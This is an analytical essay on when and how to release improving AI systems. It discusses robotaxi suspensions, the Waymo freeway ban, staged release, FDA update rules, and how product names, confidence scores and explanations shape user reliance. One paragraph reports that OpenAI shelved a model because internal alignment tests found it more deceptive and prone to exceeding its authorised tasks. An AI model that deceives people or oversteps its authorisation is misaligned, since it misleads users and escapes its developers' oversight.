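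It is also doubtful that either suspension was a backlash, in the sense of a reaction out of proportion to the failure rate. Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had perhaps a 4% chance of killing someone. The New York Times reported in the same month that the cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by their supervisors. Taking them off the road probably caused no extra deaths, because they weren't ready to replace human drivers. Cruise's crash rate is harder to judge, but a regulator can't supervise a company that withholds information about what happened.

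These cases are weaker evidence about what would happen if Waymo had a similar failure today. In 2018 and 2023, other companies could continue when one stopped. Suspending Waymo now would end most of the country's driverless rides at once.

### How a long suspension can cancel an early gain

Suppose a driverless service will prevent 100 injuries a year once it works well. If a city admits it a year early, when it is only slightly safer than human drivers, the service prevents 10 injuries in that year. Early release adds a 10% chance of a crash that leads the city to suspend the service for two years. During the suspension, 200 injuries would occur that the service would have prevented, so the expected loss is 20 injuries, twice the gain.

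The answer depends on how long the suspension lasts:

| Length of suspension | Injuries not prevented | Added chance of suspension that cancels the early gain |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 25 | 40% |
| Nine months, as for Uber's tests | 75 | 13% |
| Two years | 200 | 5% |

Only the added chance of a suspension counts against an early launch, because a later launch can also end in one. The risk of backlash is a good reason to delay a system that is barely better than the alternative, since by the timing formula a few months' delay does little harm at that point. It is a much weaker reason to delay a system that is already far better. If early release prevented 80 injuries in the first year, even a two-year suspension would cancel that gain only if early release made the suspension at least 40 percentage points more likely.

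If a city delays a good service because voters might overreact, people suffer injuries that the service would have prevented. The city can often reduce the risk of overreaction in less harmful ways. A smaller fleet has fewer crashes, a company that reports its crashes honestly gives officials less reason to shut it down, and a regulator can suspend one activity without suspending the whole service.

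### How airbags survived early deaths

The United States kept airbags even though they killed people in their early years. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate that inflating airbags had killed 320 people by January 2009, and another that frontal airbags saved 50,457 American lives between 1975 and 2017. The estimates cover different periods, but even if the number of people killed by airbags had doubled by 2017, airbags would have saved almost 80 people for each one they killed.

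Many of the victims were children or small adults who sat too close to an airbag powerful enough to stop an unbelted man. In the late 1990s, US regulators allowed carmakers to fit weaker airbags and some owners to have off switches installed. They later required airbags that adjust to the person in the seat. Without airbags, an average of about 1,200 more people would have died each year over the whole period, though far fewer in the early years, when few cars had them.

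Airbags had some advantages that a new AI system may lack. Engineers could work out why an airbag had killed someone and change the design. By the late 1990s, federal law required airbags in new cars, so a carmaker worried about the deaths couldn't drop them. Airbags are also only one case, so their survival after early failures is weak evidence of how often other technologies survive theirs.

The total also doesn't show who was harmed. A parent whose child died in a minor collision had little reason to be comforted by the number of adults airbags saved. Redesigning the airbags reduced that unfairness, while banning them would have shifted the harm to other people.

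### Releasing a system in stages

Staged release limits how many people a system can harm before anyone knows how well it works. Since April 2026, for example, California has required manufacturers of driverless cars to test them with a safety driver and then without one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The regulations also set mileage thresholds for moving between stages, as S&P Global's *California DMV adopts comprehensive autonomous vehicle rules for light- and heavy-duty fleets* reports.

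The DMV can limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive, and it requires data on miles driven (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Since July, police officers have been able to report a driverless car's apparent traffic violations to its manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond (Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

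A deployment stage works best if somebody decides in advance which results would end it and which would allow the company to expand. Otherwise the company can explain away each failure, and a nervous regulator can always ask for another month of testing.

Suppose that a city allows 100 robotaxis to drive two million miles, which takes about 100 days if each covers 200 miles a day. Over that distance, human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates would have about 7.5 injury crashes. The city could let the company expand if its cars have no more than two injury crashes, or it could allow up to five. Allowing for chance, the company would pass this often:

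| The cars' true injury crash rate | Chance of passing if the limit is two | Chance of passing if the limit is five |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 2% | 24% |
| 20% lower | 6% | 44% |
| 50% lower | 27% | 82% |
| 82% lower, as Waymo reports | 84% | Over 99% |

The stricter limit rejects nearly all cars that are no better than human drivers, but also most cars that are 50% safer. This is the same trade-off as in drug trials, except that a rejected company can keep its 100 cars on the road and try again with better software.

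A small first stage also limits the harm from a bad system. If the cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers, they would have their third injury crash after about 400,000 miles on average. By then they would have caused about one and a half more injury crashes than human drivers would have. A fleet of 10,000 such cars could do that much additional harm in a few hours, before anyone could investigate.

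### California's freeway ban

Waymo's problems on freeways show staged release partly working. Its cars had driven on California freeways for years before it began offering public rides there in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In May 2026 the company paused freeway rides because its cars had driven into construction zones, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such cases. By late July its cars were returning to freeways (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

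The fix wasn't good enough. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five of the 13 operating areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

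The ban was narrow, so Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets, where its safety record is strongest, and still tests on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. If California had suspended Waymo's whole permit, as it did with Cruise, it would have given up a large reduction in injuries on city streets because of a fault that showed up on freeways.

The incidents also show that years of testing can reveal little about unusual situations. A car can drive thousands of miles on open freeways without meeting a new lane closure or a police officer weaving across the lanes to slow traffic. Cars with the same software are more likely than human drivers to share a fault, so when one misunderstands a closure, others are likely to make the same mistake, as three did near Burlingame.

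It is hard to tell whether the ban prevents more harm than it causes. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Highway 101. But a car that enters a work zone at speed could kill several people, so the lack of injuries so far isn't very reassuring. A fair comparison would need the number of work zones that Waymo's cars passed correctly and the rate at which human drivers enter closed ones. Mileage alone wouldn't be enough, because most freeway miles contain no work zone.

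The conditions for lifting the ban are vague. Waymo must show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but Potter reports that the DMV has given no timeline. A published test would help both sides. For example, the DMV could require the cars to encounter 3,000 varied closures under supervision without entering any. A perfect result would show with 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 similar closures. The DMV would still have to decide whether that rate was safe enough.

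### Updating medical AI and holding back a language model

When a developer improves a medical AI system that regulators have already approved, they have to decide whether the update needs a new application. Hospitals may keep using an old version for months after a better one is ready if every update needs an application, but without any such requirement a developer can replace a good tool with a worse one.

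In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve some changes to medical devices in advance. In its final guidance on AI devices, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks developers to describe the changes they plan, how they will test and introduce each one, and what benefits and risks they expect. A developer that follows an approved plan can update its device without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

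A developer of breast-screening software, for instance, could promise to release an update only if it finds more cancers on a fixed set of mammograms without raising more false alarms. That would speed up small improvements, but the test wouldn't show whether radiologists become complacent once they see fewer errors. The FDA would also have to make sure the developer didn't train the software on the test mammograms.

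Developers of language models mostly set their own release standards. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

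The delay probably made little difference to users. They could keep using OpenAI's earlier models, and a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). When a better version is likely within weeks, even a modest risk of serious harm can justify holding back the current one. Holding it back would need stronger evidence if the next version were years away.

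OpenAI's decision also shows the weakness of letting developers decide when to deploy. A company that loses sales by waiting has a reason to lower its standard, and outsiders can't easily tell if it does. Publishing the standard before the tests would make it harder to lower it unnoticed.

### What each stage can and can't detect

Kalra and Paddock's formula for road deaths works for other rare failures too. If a system handles n independent decisions without a serious failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Each stage can therefore rule out rarer failures than the one before it. For a medical tool, the stages might look like this:

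| Stage | Decisions | Failure rate that a perfect record rules out | What the stage is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on past cases | 1,000 | More than 1 in 330 | How doctors and patients react to the tool's advice |
| Supervised trial | 10,000 | More than 1 in 3,300 | What happens when staff stop checking carefully |
| Release in a few hospitals | 1 million | More than 1 in 330,000 | Problems with patients or equipment that those hospitals don't have |
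| General release | 100 million | More than 1 in 33 million | Slow changes, such as loss of skill, if no hospitals are left for comparison |

The formula assumes that somebody notices every failure, but a missed tumour may go undetected for two years. A hospital that expands its use of a tool after three months without a reported failure may simply not have found the failures yet. Each stage of deployment has to last long enough for its most important harms to appear, however many decisions the tool makes in that time.

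The formula also treats the decisions as independent, which they may not be. A million scans from one brand of scanner provide little evidence of how the system will perform on another brand. An update that goes to every hospital on the same night can harm thousands of patients before the first report arrives, even if the previous version had a perfect record. Sending the update to 1% of hospitals first would reveal common faults, though everyone else would get it slightly later.

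Giving hospitals the tool in a random order would help researchers detect harms that appear slowly, because until the last hospital has it, they can compare hospitals that use it with similar ones that don't. Few organisations can install new software everywhere on the same day, so randomising the order need not slow the release.

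## What to tell users as a system improves

Even if a regulator releases an AI system at the right pace, people can still rely on it for the wrong tasks. Good information lowers trust where the system fails, raises it where the system does better than the alternative, and is updated when the system changes. A general warning can't do this. For example, a line under every chatbot answer saying that AI can make mistakes gives users as much reason to doubt a good answer as a bad one.

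Suppose a woman asks a chatbot 1,000 questions. It correctly answers 95% of the 800 routine ones and 50% of the 200 harder ones. On her own, she would correctly answer 75% of each kind.

| What she does | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 860 |
| Rejects a random fifth of the answers after a general warning | 838 |
| Answers the harder questions herself after a specific warning | 910 |

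The general warning prevents ten errors on the harder questions but causes 32 on the routine ones. General praise would have the opposite effect on someone who had been rejecting a fifth of the answers. A general warning helps a user only if the chatbot is less accurate than she is on average, so a warning that helped with an early version becomes harmful once the chatbot is more accurate than she is.

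### What drivers think "Autopilot" allows

A product's name is often the first thing a buyer learns about it. For the survey *What's in a name?*, researchers phoned 2,005 drivers in 2018 and asked each about two Level 2 driving systems, identified only by name. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the four other names, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Six per cent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems.

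Another name, Super Cruise, led people to expect too little. Cadillac designed the system so that drivers could take their hands off the wheel while watching the road, but at least two-thirds of those asked didn't think that would be safe.

People who own these cars know more about them than the system's name. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a survey of about 600 regular users, in which 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Names can't explain all of these differences, because Cadillac's commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song and its customers were older than Tesla's.

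In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) trained 90 drivers to use the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, its badges covered, and varied only how they described the system. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised what it could do, and the others learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both sets contained the same safety facts. Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a highway.

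| | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Time with hands away from the wheel | 88% | 77% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 70% | 54% |
| Drivers who knew afterwards that the system doesn't react to cars beside it | 44% | 84% |
| Drivers who took more than five seconds to retake the wheel when the system switched off | 23% | 6% |
| Share of the drive with the system on | 92–93% | 92–93% |

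All but two of the 90 drivers knew they had to keep watching the road. Many in the AutonoDrive group still believed the car would protect them from dangers it couldn't detect. The difference in slow reactions is less certain, because the groups didn't differ significantly at the four-second limit the researchers chose in advance.

The cautious description didn't reduce use of the system, which would be ideal, but a researcher in the passenger seat had asked everyone to use it as much as possible. So the experiment can't show whether a cautious name would put off people who might benefit.

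### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023 over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to Tesla's claim that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". On 16 December 2025 it ruled that the names were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). A judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid suspension of the sales licence.

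Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and kept its licence, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Carscoops' *Tesla complied with California regulators then sued them anyway* (2026) reports that Tesla also discontinued Autopilot in the United States and Canada. On 13 February, four days before the DMV confirmed that Tesla had complied, the company asked a Los Angeles court to overturn the ruling, calling it baseless (Konnath, 2026, in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*).

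In a separate case in October 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Californian customers to bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

The DMV's ruling is about misleading advertising, so it doesn't establish that the names caused crashes. The advertisements it covers began in May 2021, more than four years before the ruling, which came too late to do much for the people who bought cars in the meantime.

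A name is a poor way to describe a system that is still improving, because companies rarely change names. People who bought Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" in 2021 had to supervise it, though the name may one day be accurate. Adding "Supervised" helps because it describes the driver's job today, and Tesla could drop the word if that job ever ended.

A dashboard can show drivers what the system is doing at any moment, if they understand the display. In another experiment that IIHS describes, 80 people watched videos of a Mercedes dashboard. Most of those without training struggled to tell when the car had stopped steering itself. Many of those given a brief introduction to the icons could tell, though they often couldn't explain why it had stopped.

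### Confidence scores

An AI system can also show how confident it is in each answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, then showed them advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and let them change their answers. The advice was right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where correct advice had a high label or wrong advice had a low one, but by only two points where the labels were reversed.

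Misleading labels made both errors more common. Compared with accurate labels, they led to scores about three times as high on the study's measure of giving up a correct answer for wrong advice, and almost 12 times as high on its measure of rejecting correct advice. A developer that makes its system sound too modest, perhaps to avoid complaints, can therefore cause a lot of under-reliance.

The 20 points are more than a real system could deliver, because no system's confidence perfectly predicts whether it is right. Everyone also got the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. People paid attention to the labels even though only eight of the 15 high or low labels were accurate.

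*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) seems to point the other way. The gap between people's confidence in their own judgement and their accuracy shrank by about a third among those who worked with an AI system's original, miscalibrated confidence scores, but not among those who saw corrected ones. The errors in the AI's confidence may have happened to offset the errors in people's own. But Fregosi and colleagues' results suggest that distorted scores make people worse at knowing when to accept advice, which is a different skill from judging their own accuracy.

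### When explanations help

Developers often add explanations to an AI's answers, hoping they will help users spot mistakes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first tested this with 27 people solving visual puzzles with a missing panel. People chose the right panel 37% of the time alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation as well made them more confident, but their accuracy was about the same, at 49%.

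The researchers then compared explanations with the probabilities the AI assigned to each possible answer. They used visual puzzles in one experiment and logic questions from a law school admissions test in another. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right on six questions out of ten.

| | Correct AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, with explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57% |
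| Visual puzzles, with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions, AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions, with explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions, with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people shown probabilities corrected more than twice as many errors as people shown explanations. But the differences across the groups were not statistically significant (p = .055), and the explanations and probabilities came from different AI models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

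Even if the difference is real, the better display depends on how often the AI is right, because people shown probabilities also accepted fewer correct answers. If people always behaved this way, probabilities would lead to more correct decisions when the AI was right less than about 72% of the time, and explanations would lead to more above that. A developer that picked a display for an early version should therefore test it again on a later one.

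On the logic questions, explanations helped people both accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, and the improvement in overall accuracy was significant. A reader can follow a written argument and find the step that fails, which is harder with a verbal description of a visual pattern. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) supports this interpretation. People over-relied on the AI less when the researchers made its mistakes more obvious, for instance by highlighting where its route crossed a wall.

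When users can't check the reasoning, an explanation may only make the answer more persuasive. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies, which found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust even in incorrect recommendations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions, while sources encouraged them to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. A chatbot user asking about a voting deadline probably gains more from a link to the official page than from another paragraph of reasoning.

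### How well the system did on similar cases

Companies often publish a single accuracy figure for a whole system. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a figure helps. They gave 272 participants 40 short profiles each and asked them to judge whether the person in each profile earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right on 80% of the profiles.

| What people saw | Correct judgements |
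|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI answer only | 79.0% |
| AI answer, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| AI answer, and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| AI answer, and its confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Telling people that the AI was right 80% of the time made little difference, perhaps because it didn't help them work out which answers were wrong.

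Participants who saw the AI's accuracy on similar people alongside its answer followed correct advice more often than those who saw only the answer. They also followed wrong advice less often when that accuracy was low. But the researchers had chosen half of the AI's errors so that the accuracy figure would be misleadingly high, and in those cases participants who saw it followed wrong advice more often. Confidence scores had the same three effects.

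*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies this experiment to doctors and describes information about similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong. The experiment's results don't support that. In those cases, the information made people more likely to accept wrong advice than seeing only the answer did, and it was not significantly better than a confidence score.

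The benefit was also small, at one or two more correct judgements out of 40. The researchers separately recruited the people who worked without AI, so the comparison with them is less reliable. Participants also learned after every judgement whether they had been right, feedback that chatbot users often don't get.

Showing results for similar cases is harder when a system keeps changing. If an AI system got 18 of 20 similar cases right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. After an update, those 20 results come from the old version. Before releasing each new version, a developer could test it on the same past cases, as long as it wasn't trained on them, and publish the results by task. Someone who asks a chatbot about registering to vote would learn more from its error rate on voting questions than from its overall score.

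### Making people check

Designers can also make it harder for users to accept an answer without thinking, an approach called cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some of the 199 people in the analysis saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

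Forcing people to think reduced the share of wrong suggestions they followed from 64% to 48%. When the AI was wrong, they picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion at once. People without AI still did better on those questions, at 49%.

Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these figures imply that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing seems to have made people reject some correct suggestions too, though a difference this small could be due to chance. If the difference is real, forcing improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by almost four percentage points.

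Cognitive forcing also takes time and can frustrate users. A 30-second wait before each of 100 decisions takes 50 minutes out of a working day. Participants also rated the designs that used forcing as more complex. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most, while the improvement among the others was small enough to be due to chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that best reduce over-reliance are often the ones users find most frustrating.

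Evaluative AI gives people evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people took longer with it than with a plain recommendation and were no more accurate.

Forced checks make more sense for the few decisions where the system often fails or an error would be dangerous. If only five of the day's 100 decisions trigger the 30-second wait, staff wait two and a half minutes in total. Penda Health's tool in Nairobi is similar, since only a red light forces the clinician to stop and read. As the system improves, the designer should review which decisions still need a check. Otherwise staff will keep losing time checking for errors the system no longer makes.

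### Reaching people who gave up on an earlier version

Confidence scores and forced checks reach only people who still use the system. Someone who abandoned an early version needs a reason to try again, and a notice about a new version could provide one.

In the earlier example of slow learning, a woman who had seen ten answers from an old version needed 20 from the improved one before she switched to it. If a notice persuaded her to count the ten old answers as only two, she would need four new answers.

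A notice about an improvement works only if users believe it. Companies praise nearly every release, so users have little reason to react to another claim of a smarter model. They can check a more specific claim, for example that the new version got 90 of 100 tax questions right and the old one 60. The notice should also list tasks at which the new version is worse. Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to revise an estimate when a result surprised them, which suggests putting the task that changed most at the top.

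Letting people try the system changes their minds more effectively, but it can make them trust it too much. In Singer and Jenness's experiment, people had more confidence in the car after the drive, even in situations it couldn't handle. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly believed the car would slow down for a tight curve when they had set the speed too high rose from 27% to 62%. Drivers who had learned about the system from an in-person demonstration were also the least likely to take back control within four seconds.

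A trial should therefore include cases the system gets wrong. A hospital that wants doctors to reconsider a sepsis model could let them try the new version on past patients, including some whose sepsis it missed. The doctors would see that it had improved without concluding that they could stop looking for sepsis themselves.

Overstating what a system can do can reduce people's trust in it once they have used it for a while. Singer and Jenness describe an experiment by Beggiato and Krems (2013) in which 51 people read about a cruise control system that adjusts its own speed, then used it on three simulated drives over six weeks. One group read an accurate description, another read one that left out problems, and the third read one that included problems that didn't exist. Trust fell with experience in the group whose description left out problems, and that group ended up trusting the system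 least. Trust generally rose in the other two groups.

The participants kept using the system because they were in a study, but a buyer who reads about faults it doesn't have may never try it. Understatement is therefore not necessarily the safer mistake.

In a later study by Beggiato and colleagues, 15 drivers used a similar system on ten trips over two months. Their trust settled after about five trips, or three and a half hours of driving, and they tended to forget limits they had read about but not experienced. A driver who reads a warning once, when she buys the car, is therefore likely to forget it long before she meets the rare failure it describes. Carmakers could repeat the warning when the car approaches the kind of road where the failure happens.

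### Safety records and disclosure after a failure

An overall safety record helps people decide whether to use a system at all, but it does little to help them judge a single answer. The record needs to show how much the system was used and how it compares with the alternative. A headline that gives only the number of Waymo's injury crashes sounds alarming to readers who don't know how far the cars drove or how many such crashes human drivers would have had on the same streets.

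A company that reports even minor incidents can look worse than one that reports only what the law requires, unless regulators make both report the same figures.

Disclosure matters most just after a failure, when people are deciding how widely to distrust the system. An incomplete account can worsen the damage, as it seems to have done for Cruise. A useful account covers what happened, how often it happens, which versions are affected, and what users should do until the company has fixed it. It should also include evidence of what the failure doesn't affect. Waymo's trouble with construction zones on freeways, for example, is a weak reason to avoid its cars on city streets, where their record is good.

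### A sample notice for robotaxi passengers

Using Waymo's figures and its record in 2026, a notice to passengers might look like this:

| Part of the notice | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Our cars drive you on ordinary city streets. You don't need to supervise them. |
| Comparison | By June 2026, our cars had been in 183 crashes with injuries, whoever was at fault, in 271 million miles. We estimate that human drivers would have had about 1,020 on the same streets. |
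| What we don't know | We haven't driven far enough to measure how our cars affect the risk of death. We have little experience of snow. |
| Known failures | On freeways, our cars have entered closed construction zones. One tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. |
| What changed | We resumed freeway rides in the summer after working on the construction-zone problem, but it happened again in November. We have stopped all driverless freeway rides. |
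| Date | 5 December 2026. We will replace this notice when we publish new crash figures or resume freeway rides. |

The comparison is for people who heard about the freeway ban and concluded that the cars are dangerous everywhere. The known failures are for people who have had 50 smooth rides and assume the cars can drive safely in any conditions. In a city where the service is new, the notice should add that the figures come from other places.

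Few passengers would read all of it while waiting for a car. The booking screen could show the comparison and the freeway limit, with a link to the rest. A regulator should check the figures, because the company gains from choosing a flattering comparison.

Waymo could also test the notice before using it everywhere, by showing it to half of its new customers and a general safety message to the other half. A good notice would lead more people to choose the car for trips on city streets and fewer to believe it can handle a closed freeway lane. Waymo would have to measure both, because an ordinary advertisement could also increase bookings.
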